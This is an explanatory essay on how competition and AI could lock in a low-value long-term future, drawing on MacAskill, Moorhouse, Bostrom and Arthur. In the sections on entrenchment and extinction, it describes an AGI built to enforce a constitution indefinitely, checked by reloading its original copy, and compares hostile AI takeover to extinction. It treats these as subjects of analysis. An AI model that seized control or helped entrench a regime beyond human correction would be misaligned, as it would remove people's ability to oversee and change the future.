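A locked-in future can keep changing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain moment if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial chance afterwards. They are especially interested in values. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a small part of the original range and are very unlikely ever to adopt any others.

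The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks this is the best definition available but dislikes the term. "Lock-in" suggests a situation nobody can change, but the rulers of a lasting regime might be able to change it and never want to. There is also no sharp line between an event that locks something in and one that only makes it more likely. If either the United States or China became dominant after the invention of superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but the long-run prospects could still depend on which country had won. MacAskill therefore prefers *persistent path-dependence*, meaning an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is.

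Competition could cause lock-in by halting technological progress or by changing what powerful agents want, the two routes that Assadi describes. It could also do so if one competitor won and used AI to preserve whatever values it then held.

### When technology stops changing

Assadi thinks rapid technological change currently protects many practices that competition would otherwise remove. A practice that is advantageous at one level of technology needs time to spread through the whole population, a process called a *selective sweep*, and new technology can cancel the advantage before the sweep is complete. Suppose that countries with a certain harsh form of government start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and that the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows by 1 per cent a year. They need about 920 years to reach 99 per cent. If a new technology cancels their advantage after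 50 years, they will have reached only 1.6 per cent.

If discovery slows down enough, the most competitive practice can finish displacing the others. No new discovery then changes which practice is most competitive, and anyone who tries a kinder but less competitive one loses ground. Because competition reverses these departures, the result lasts without anyone having to defend it.

The main doubt is whether discovery will ever slow down that much. Barnett's calculation showed that productivity can't keep growing at a steady rate forever, but small discoveries might continue for far longer, and one of them could change which practice wins. MacAskill expects the pace to fall well before *technological maturity*, the state in which people have discovered nearly all useful technologies, because inventors will already have explored most of the possibilities. Assadi's argument requires only a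 slower pace. In the example, the sweep has time to finish if major discoveries are more than about a thousand years apart. A later discovery could still end the winning practice's dominance, as industry ended the dominance of farming, but it would only start another contest, with no guarantee of a better result.

Competition might also fail to settle down even if technology stood still. Suppose raiders rob traders, who have few weapons. Fortified states then wear the raiders down, and traders outgrow the fortified states because they don't pay for walls. This cycle can continue indefinitely. But MacAskill points out that a society can also become locked into a narrow range of changing states, such as booms and busts. Whether the cycle locks in a low-value future depends on how good its phases are. If the three phases last equally long and achieve 2, 5 and 8 per cent of the good that was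 possible, the average stays at 5 per cent forever. If the traders' phase achieves 80 per cent instead of 8, the average rises to 29 per cent.

### When the people choosing have changed

If technology stalled, people who were unhappy with the contest could still agree to end it. Under Assadi's other mechanism, they would no longer want to.

The earlier growth example shows why the timing of an agreement matters. The spenders held 91 per cent of all resources after 250 periods but only 1 per cent after 1,006. Suppose both sides agree to stop competing and give everyone votes over the future in proportion to their wealth. If they agree after 250 periods, the spenders mostly get the future they want. If they wait until period 1,006, the growers have 99 per cent of the votes, and the agreement preserves the outcome that competition has already produced.

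Assadi suggests that digital minds could lose goals that no longer helped them compete, much as the ancestors of whales lost their feet. Such minds would have no reason to restore those goals, even once they had the resources to do so.

If competition could change minds this much, however, later influences might change them again. Random drift seems unlikely to help, since it has no tendency to restore what competition removed. A better hope is that careful thought would lead very different minds to the same moral conclusions. Assadi discusses the possibility that there are objective moral facts and that future people will come to agree about them, as they probably will about physics. But Carlsmith's example of brilliant mathematicians with one useful false belief suggests that selection could keep even very intelligent minds from reaching the truth.

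Technology could also make people unable to change their minds. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot could become incapable of doubt, and a political extremist could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone could also choose to want to obey a certain teacher and to want to keep that desire. Competition might reward such people because they would be reliable allies, but their rigidity would be a disadvantage while circumstances kept changing.

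### When a winner entrenches its values

Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent. One of MacAskill's examples is Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Mary's policy didn't last because she died and couldn't control what her successor believed, but AI might remove both limits.

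Drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill describes how a single dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
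4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Assadi notes that owners may be able to reset a working AGI that has drifted. The plan depends on AI that does what its makers intend, so solving alignment would make this kind of permanence easier to achieve.

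The rulers might not need a constitution if they could live forever. In another of MacAskill's examples, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AIs, and their makers can choose what the AIs want. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it would not need to spy on them.

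A society could also make its values permanent without a dictator by designing every new mind to share its current moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them. Moral progress may work in a similar way. If so, designing minds this way could end that progress.

Such arrangements don't require a single world power. Two countries could have AGIs enforce a treaty between them, provided that each could verify the goals of the other's AGIs. Groups that could defend their star systems might also keep them indefinitely.

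The kind of future that becomes permanent depends on how the winner won. A winner that gave up leisure, scruples or consciousness to get ahead might write a constitution that never restores them. But a winner that had only postponed its aims, like Carlsmith's utilitarian, could write those aims into the constitution and protect them just as securely.

Leaders wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to secure it for another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. He suggests that America's founders may have achieved it without knowing. Their liberal values have survived for more than two centuries, and would last much longer if the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on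 them. Assadi quotes one of the founders, John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

Making each period twice as long as the last isn't quite enough to make power permanent. If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, their chance of surviving 20 periods, or about ten million years, is only 12 per cent. They also have to reduce the risk of losing power in each period. If they halve it every period, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

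Outside shocks make it hard for a regime to become permanent. Assadi imagines someone in AD 600 wondering whether any state would come to control the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. They would have thought about the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. MacAskill expects superintelligent planners to foresee much more than past rulers could, and to manage floods, droughts and disease. But even a regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapse per century would last only about 10,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to reduce that risk to about one in 14 million per century.

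Contact with a civilisation from another planet could restart competition. The regime could also run into trouble from within, because after a thousand years the original AGI might have to judge successors far more capable than itself. Permanence is still possible, but these difficulties suggest that a regime could last a very long time by human standards and still control only a small part of the future.

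### Could an early lead be enough?

A competitor might gain its lead through popularity instead of force. If an AI system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an early but merely adequate system could shut out a better one. Economists say such a technology has *increasing returns* to adoption.

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. At first, drivers choose at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody joins it, and no driver can gain by switching. Something as small as a dog running into the road might decide which side wins, and that side need not be the better one.

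In Arthur's simplest model, half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives an example in which a technology is worth 2 extra points to buyers who prefer it, and 1 more point to everyone for every ten people who have already bought it. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. Either technology is equally likely to win, and it takes about 440 purchases on average for one to do so.

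In that example, neither technology is better for everyone. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) also considers a case in which all buyers have the same preferences and one technology is better for everyone, at least after enough people have adopted it.

| Earlier buyers of that technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
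| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer can get 10 points from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. B's payoff stays at 4 while A's rises, so every later buyer chooses A too. If the payoffs go up after every tenth buyer, the first 100 buyers get 1,450 points in total. They would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B, because its payoff would have risen faster. After 100 buyers have chosen A, a small subsidy for B would make no difference, because a new buyer would still be much better off with A.

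In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that anyone who knows these payoffs can profit from them. B's owner could pay the first ten buyers slightly more than 6 points each and the next ten slightly more than 3, or about 90 points in total. B would then be as good as an unused A, and would soon be better. The owner could recover the 90 points by charging more to the 31st to 50th buyers. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but B creates more value in the long run, so its owner could afford to spend more.

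Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a choice as a market failure if it looks wrong only in hindsight. For an error to be avoidable, someone must know about the better technology, or be able to find out, and yet nobody manages to profit by promoting it. They think this combination is rare. In their main example, Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS machines arrived in 1977 with four hours of recording time to Betamax's two, and outsold Betamax within months.

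Other early leads have lasted. George Stephenson built some of the first modern railways with the same track width as the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Puffert reports that more than half the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually favoured wider track. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors became dominant despite a reputation as inferior, largely because the US Navy had developed them early for submarines. The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David presented as an inferior design that typists were stuck with. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put the advantage of its best-known rival at no more than 2 to 6 per cent. So an early lead can persist for generations, but it is harder to show that it causes a large loss.

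The objection is also weaker when the stakes are moral. Puffert replies that people seldom know the eventual payoffs of a new technology. If nobody could have known that a popular AI system would lead to a poor future, Liebowitz and Margolis would call the choice bad luck, but the future would be just as poor. Their solution works only if someone can collect payment from those who benefit. Most people who would benefit from a better long-term future don't exist yet, so they can't pay anyone to subsidise the better system.

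Some features of AI markets fit Arthur's model. Developers learn from the people who use their systems, as OpenAI did from ChatGPT users' ratings, and income from a popular system helps pay for the next one. Businesses build software and train staff around a particular supplier. If AI systems come to deal mainly with each other, they will also benefit from shared conventions, much as the mental modules Bostrom describes spread because they followed a common standard.

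In other respects, the AI market fits Arthur's theory less well. Arthur assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies, but AI companies own their systems and can sell them below cost to attract early customers. Rivals borrow the leader's ideas, so the leader doesn't keep all the benefit of its experience. Many customers can use several systems at once. The benefits of having more users may also level off, and Arthur found that rival technologies can share the market when that happens. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre, illustrates his theory with Google and Facebook, whose dominance may owe something to chance, but both overtook services that became popular before them.

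A standard also tends to last only as long as the technology that uses it. Railway track width, for example, stops mattering when nobody runs trains. An early lead in AI is therefore unlikely to determine the distant future by itself. It could matter much more if the leading company or country used its temporary advantage to begin the kind of entrenchment MacAskill describes.

### Would the effects wash out?

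A broader objection is that anything people do now will *wash out*, meaning that it will eventually make no predictable difference to how good the future is. People who believe this often make an exception for human extinction, because its effects obviously last.

MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances are about one half, extinction would leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction therefore mostly affects who lives in the region. This is even clearer for preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks that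 civilisation would be worse is already judging the quality of the distant future.

This reply works against people who worry about AI takeover but dismiss every other lasting influence on the future's quality. It doesn't show that any particular influence will last. To argue that one could, MacAskill relies on mechanisms such as AI-enforced constitutions and designed successors. He also compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end in stability, but not that history will. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

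Even if the effects of today's choices fade, the future might not recover from competition. Arthur shows that when a technology becomes less rewarding as more people use it, the market ends up in the same place whatever happened first. Competition among AI systems could likewise keep returning to the same poor result. If it always favoured agents that cared only about growth, the benefits of a wise treaty or a good century would fade too. The objection that effects fade is a serious problem for the idea that one winner could fix its values forever, because that requires the effects of a single victory to last. It matters much less to the idea that competition could keep the future low-value once technology stops changing, since the competitive pressure would continue whatever anyone had done earlier.

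## How much value would be lost?

A low-value future locked in by competition could still be pleasant to live in. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought paper by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people living on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. Most people would be delighted to leave such a world to their descendants, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill think it might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

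Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures on a scale where extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future counts as 1. The best feasible future is about as good as the outcome humanity would reach if it did better than in 99.99 per cent of the ways history might go. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great". They use gambles to define the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who values common-sense utopia at less than 0.5 must therefore prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that such preferences can seem bizarre.

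One participant in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* argued that a low-scoring future need not be barren or hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might score just as low.

### How one mistake could remove most of the value

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see these things as wrong. According to many moral views, something comparable is happening today. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die from preventable diseases, and opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

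Future societies could make larger mistakes without noticing. If people own conscious digital workers as they own software, the workers may be much worse off than they could have been. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A society might also fill itself with machines in permanent bliss, and it would lose nearly all the value it could have had if a good life also requires knowledge and friendship. A society of scholars and friends would be making the same kind of mistake if only experience matters.

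Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth. Its average score is 0.73, but the product is only 0.03. If five factors each take a random score between 0 and 1, the expected product is (1/2)^5, which is also about 0.03. About one in a thousand of these futures reaches 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent reach 0.24.

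On this model, competition looks especially dangerous because selection would need to remove only one factor, such as consciousness. But the model assumes that the factors are unrelated, and a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as when they are unrelated. If value were the sum of the factors instead of their product, a future that failed completely on one of five equal factors could still keep four-fifths of the possible value.

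### Does value have a ceiling?

On a *resource-proportional* view, using twice as much matter and energy equally well produces twice as much value. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could have achieved.

They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats whether the best uses are so much better as an open question. People's sense of brightness or loudness grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure.

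On a *bounded* view, value has a ceiling, and each addition matters less as the total approaches it. This fits the intuition that a common-sense utopia is already nearly as good as a future needs to be.

Suppose competition leaves agents with good aims only 1 per cent of cosmic resources, and the other 99 per cent goes to worthless uses. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the good agents hold about 10^20. To model the view that value is bounded, let the value be n/(n + 1), where n is the number of star systems that agents use well. The value of a utopia around a single star is then half the upper limit.

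| Star systems used well | Value with a ceiling | Value in proportion to resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10^−22 |
| 99 | 0.99 | about 10^−20 |
| 10^20 (1% of the total) | within 10^−20 of 1 | 0.01 |
| 10^22 (all of them) | within 10^−22 of 1 | 1 |

The same outcome is a 99 per cent loss on the proportional view and almost perfect on the other. If locusts took a tenth of space before secure borders stopped them, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 28 per cent, but only on the proportional view.

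The good result on the bounded view depends on the rivals' share having zero value, but its value could be negative. A bounded view might count good and bad things separately, with a limit on each. Suppose that one in 10^20 of the rivals' star systems contains as much suffering as a good system contains happiness. There would then be 99 bad systems, with a value of −0.99 under the same formula, so the total would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.01. On the proportional view, 99 bad systems would barely change the total, because there are 10^20 good ones.

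A bounded view could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then 10^20 systems of suffering would cancel 10^20 systems of happiness, leaving the future no better than extinction. Adding one more happy system would take it halfway to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible.

The ceiling is also less reassuring if it applies to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations. Humans could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so keeping 1 per cent of the resources would again secure only about 1 per cent of the difference humans could make. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are hard to satisfy.

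The proportional view also has problems. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill considers a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the usual size. On the proportional view, the gamble is better than a guaranteed utopia of the usual size because its expected value is twice as high. MacAskill finds this hard to accept but says he has no alternative that he is excited about.

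The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer for combining the two views make the loss in the 1 per cent case look closer to 99 per cent than to nothing, because they give the proportional view more influence over choices between good futures. An average that gives each view equal weight would put the loss at about half, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views. They reject this assumption. On that assumption, when astronomers began to realise in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the proportional view would have become almost irrelevant to everyday choices, even though the discovery meant there was more to gain.

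### Will anyone aim at the good?

People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers want to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers futures in which most people, some people or nobody aims at the good. To aim at the good in this sense, a person must want whatever is really best and be willing to change plans if they learn that something else is better.

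Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will do this. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because both help with almost any goal. That agreement is weak evidence of what they would do with unlimited means, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't act on them. If there are none, people who think carefully have no single view to converge on. Great wealth might make people more generous, because extra luxuries soon add little. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, while the roughly $16 trillion they own could earn $800 billion a year.

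Even a well-meaning majority could fail to get the future it wants if competition draws it into a negative-sum race. But this would be the easiest case to fix, because people who all want the same future have little reason to refuse an agreement.

Even if only some people aim at the good, they could achieve much of it through trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small group holds the proportional view. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create minds that have both. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of compromise is the most likely route to a mostly great future.

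How much value trade could save depends on what the good agents' rivals want. Suppose the good agents hold 1 per cent of resources, and everyone else would be content with a hundredth of what they own and would trade away the rest for little in return. The good agents could then end up with about 99 per cent of everything. But owners who are easily satisfied have little reason to keep growing, so their share tends to shrink over a long competition. If growers or locusts have replaced them, the new owners always want more resources, and good agents who start with 1 per cent could end up with little more than that. Good agents would therefore do best to bargain early, before competition has removed the owners who want least.

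Threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. In both cases, Bob would have preferred a world in which Alice did not exist.

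Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous, because bad things may count for more than good ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Suppose 5 per cent of resources goes into carrying out threats and the other 95 per cent to the best possible uses. If suffering counts ten times as much, the future is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 of the best possible one, so it is no longer mostly great.

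Competition would probably make the problem of threats worse. Agents with good aims may be unwilling to make threats, so ruthless rivals could take their resources through extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented such extortion, or that it would last. They add that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats will encourage them.

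If nobody aims at the good, it can come about only as a by-product. Evolution produced wings without anyone wanting them, and bakers feed their customers to earn a living. Almost any ambitious agent will want knowledge and engineering, so a future full of such agents would have some value if those things are good in themselves. But a person who wants books only for what they teach will own far fewer than one who wants as many books as possible. Similarly, unrestrained competition would keep valuable things only if they helped agents compete, and only in the quantities that did so. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough for a mostly great future.

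In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised that to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about trade and compromise.

### Comparison with extinction and takeover

MacAskill uses similar figures to compare survival with the quality of what follows. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover this century, and the future would be worth 0.1 if it does, where the best possible future is worth 1. Removing the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the risk.

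The 0.72 covers every reason the future might fall short, and most of them would remain if competition ended. To isolate the effect of competition, suppose a surviving future is normally worth 0.1, but competition erodes that value to 0.01 in one surviving future out of five. Removing the risk to survival would then add about 0.016, and preventing value erosion would add about 0.014. The one-in-five figure is only illustrative, but it shows that value erosion could be as serious as the risks to survival without accounting for most of the gap between the likely future and the best one.

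MacAskill groups takeover with extinction in his survival figure because he treats both as nearly total losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* also counts evolution that permanently removes everything of value as an existential catastrophe. Competition might do less damage and leave good agents with their 1 per cent, whereas a hostile AI that took everything would leave them with nothing. On the bounded view, keeping that 1 per cent makes competition far less bad than a takeover, provided the rivals don't cause much suffering. On the proportional view, the two are almost equally bad.

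Partial losses like this matter for Bostrom's proposed rule of maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule works well if nearly every future is either excellent or worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many futures could fall in between, because groups may divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly. Suppose a measure would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make every later century 5 per cent worse. Under Bostrom's rule we should adopt it, even though it would lower expected value from 99 per cent to 95 per cent of the value of surviving without it. A critic replied that if a very large number of groups shared space, their differences would average out, and surviving until they spread would again matter most.

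MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, which suggests how much could soon be settled. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with even odds today, a fall of a third could mean that by 2100 the chance of the good outcome will be about 79 or 21 per cent.

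The other reasons include lasting dictatorships and the division of space. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it, and he doesn't say how much of the fall would come from competition.

### Why extinction might still come first

The bounded view gives one reason to prioritize preventing extinction. If an ordinary good future is already close to the maximum possible value, survival secures most of what can be gained. Another reason is that extinction would kill everyone alive today, and they may have a stronger claim on us than people who don't yet exist.

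MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that improving the distant future may be too hard. In Tremlett's debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that extinction is certain to last, whereas the effects of better values or institutions might fade. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen was inclined to think extinction is at least as likely, though he said much depends on what counts as lock-in. MacAskill roughly guessed that there is a 1 to 5 per cent chance that this century brings a point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth.

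Another participant argued that preventing extinction should be easier because far more people want to do it. MacAskill agreed, but saw this as a reason to work on neglected problems instead. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. On that figure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Hardly anyone would pay to make better use of distant galaxies, so early work on that might achieve more. Others doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could be applied to extinction.

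The philosopher Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that so much is at stake that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could have a very high expected value. But *High risk, low reward* argues that the more danger humanity faces, the less it gains from reducing existential risk. If humanity survived this century but faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every later one, it could expect to last only about four more. Such a high risk also weakens the case for improving the distant future, because humanity would probably not survive to see it.

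MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated. If so, it would be more vulnerable than most to value erosion, and saving it would achieve less than we would estimate from the average value of the future.

### Can anyone tell which futures are better?

If one hidden mistake can ruin a future, and nobody knows which moral view is right, it is hard to be confident that a future without harmful competition would be better than one with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that reasoning clearly about the value of the future is very hard, and that there is often no safe option that most moral views would accept.

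MacAskill's reply to the wash-out objection applies here too. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run is already comparing distant futures, and he sees no good reason to trust that comparison while refusing to compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. But a sceptic could consistently reject both comparisons.

MacAskill also thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. Competition threatens this state because views that don't help their holders compete can disappear before anyone has had time to judge them.

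Some comparisons are also easier than the objection suggests. Very few moral views imply that a galaxy of unconscious factories, or of miserable workers, would be better than common-sense utopia. It is much harder to compare an ambitious, planned future with a pleasant one that competition has narrowed, because the planner could make one of the mistakes that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe.

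## Can the outcome be prevented, and at what cost?

Bostrom argues that even if the agents that care only about growth are the fittest, people can intervene in evolution to stop them from taking over the future. People could prevent low-value agents from arising, or change laws and institutions so that eudaemonic agents do best. Either way they would have to act together, because if only some people chose a eudaemonic life while others maximised their growth, the growth-maximisers would prevail.

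### Stopping low-value agents from arising

Random copying errors would be easy to prevent. Engineers could check copies against the original and encrypt the design of a self-copying machine so that almost any accidental change would break it.

But new kinds of agent can appear without copying errors. Combining modules from different uploaded minds may have unexpected results. People also change as they mature, enhance their abilities or encounter new ideas, and some could end up caring only about growth. To rule this out, a society might have to ban experiments, enhancement and social reform. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

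It might also be too late to prevent the outcome. Some people alive today would probably copy themselves as often as they could and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population, and a few would be enough to bring the outcome about, since starting with fewer of them hardly delays their spread.

He therefore thinks prevention can support other measures but can't work alone. A law against building powerful AI that is hostile to human values makes sense, because the harm is clear and the ban would require fairly little sacrifice.

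### Changing what succeeds

Every society already influences who prospers in it. For example, a talent for fraud is worth more where courts are weak. Because the rules partly determine who is fit, Bostrom objects to describing help for eudaemonic agents as support for the unfit.

The simplest rule would ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions. This would be wasteful, because in Bostrom's scenario outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Uploads would then outsource only where they gained the most from it, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

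The growth example shows how this could work. Growers expand by 10 per cent a period and spenders by 9 per cent. Suppose each side holds half of all resources, and a government takes 5 per cent of the growers' returns and gives it to the spenders, who reinvest it. Both sides then grow by 9.5 per cent, and the spenders keep their half while spending a tenth of their own returns on art and friendship.

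The tax rate needed depends on when the government acts. If the spenders still hold 99 per cent of resources, the growers have too little to fund a useful subsidy, so the tax has to slow the growers by itself, which takes a rate of nearly 10 per cent. If the spenders are down to 1 per cent, a tax of 0.1 per cent would stop the decline, but it would preserve only that remaining 1 per cent.

The government would not have to eliminate the growers. Bostrom expects many non-eudaemonic agents to be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. His goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total above zero. Unconscious robots that owned property might raise that total even while reducing the eudaemonic agents' share of all resources. For example, eudaemonic agents would have more with 40 per cent of a thousand star systems than with 90 per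 cent of a hundred.

### Why not leave it to the market?

People who value friendship and art can already spend their own money on them, and governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that free choice would be enough in this case.

The first is theft. If non-eudaemonic agents became very powerful, they could take what others owned through a coup, a series of small attacks or laws that favoured them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects they would lose more than they took. Even perfect policing would protect only existing property, which does not yet include the stars.

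His next reason is value drift. Some eudaemonic agents would change their preferences or have offspring with different ones. Unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction, the eudaemonic population would shrink. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" might help. Before altering their own mind, a person would give trusted friends the power to reverse the change if their earlier self would have rejected it. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this.

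The last reason is free riding. Suppose a million people each value the survival of eudaemonic life into the distant future at $1,000, and that securing it would require a fund of $100 million. If everyone paid $100, everyone would be $900 better off. But if the benefit rises in proportion to the fund, each person's own $100 brings them only a tenth of a cent of benefit, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

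An ordinary government can deal with theft and free riding on its own territory, since it has police and can collect taxes. The need to prevent them therefore supports having some government, but Bostrom needs a further argument to show that that government has to cover the whole world.

### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

According to that argument, selection also acts on governments, so a country that protects its spenders from growers at home can still be outgrown by other countries. Suppose the country with the 5 per cent tax has a neighbour of equal size where everyone is a grower. The taxed country expands by 9.5 per cent a period and its neighbour by 10 per cent. After a thousand periods, the taxed country has about 1 per cent of their combined resources.

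Its leaders might also foresee this and abandon the policy early. Bostrom points out that fear of losing could bring about almost at once what selection alone would take a long time to do.

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can adopt policies that reduce output and still survive. His examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton might interfere very little in most people's lives, and it could permit experiments as long as it could step in when one turned dangerous.

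A government on Earth could not police another galaxy, so Bostrom suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws. One of these laws would require settlers to pass the same desire on to their descendants. The singleton could delay settlement until it knew how to instill this desire reliably.

Bostrom also complicates his own argument by suggesting that if property rights broke down and a war over resources followed, the more efficient agents might not win. The fitter species usually wins in nature, but intelligent agents can form alliances, and there is no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side. Unlike today's shifting alliances, theirs could be permanent, because advanced minds might be able to scan each other and fix their own motives. Rival coalitions would then compete for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents could offer their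 support in exchange for protection. If their coalition won, it could never break its promise to protect them.

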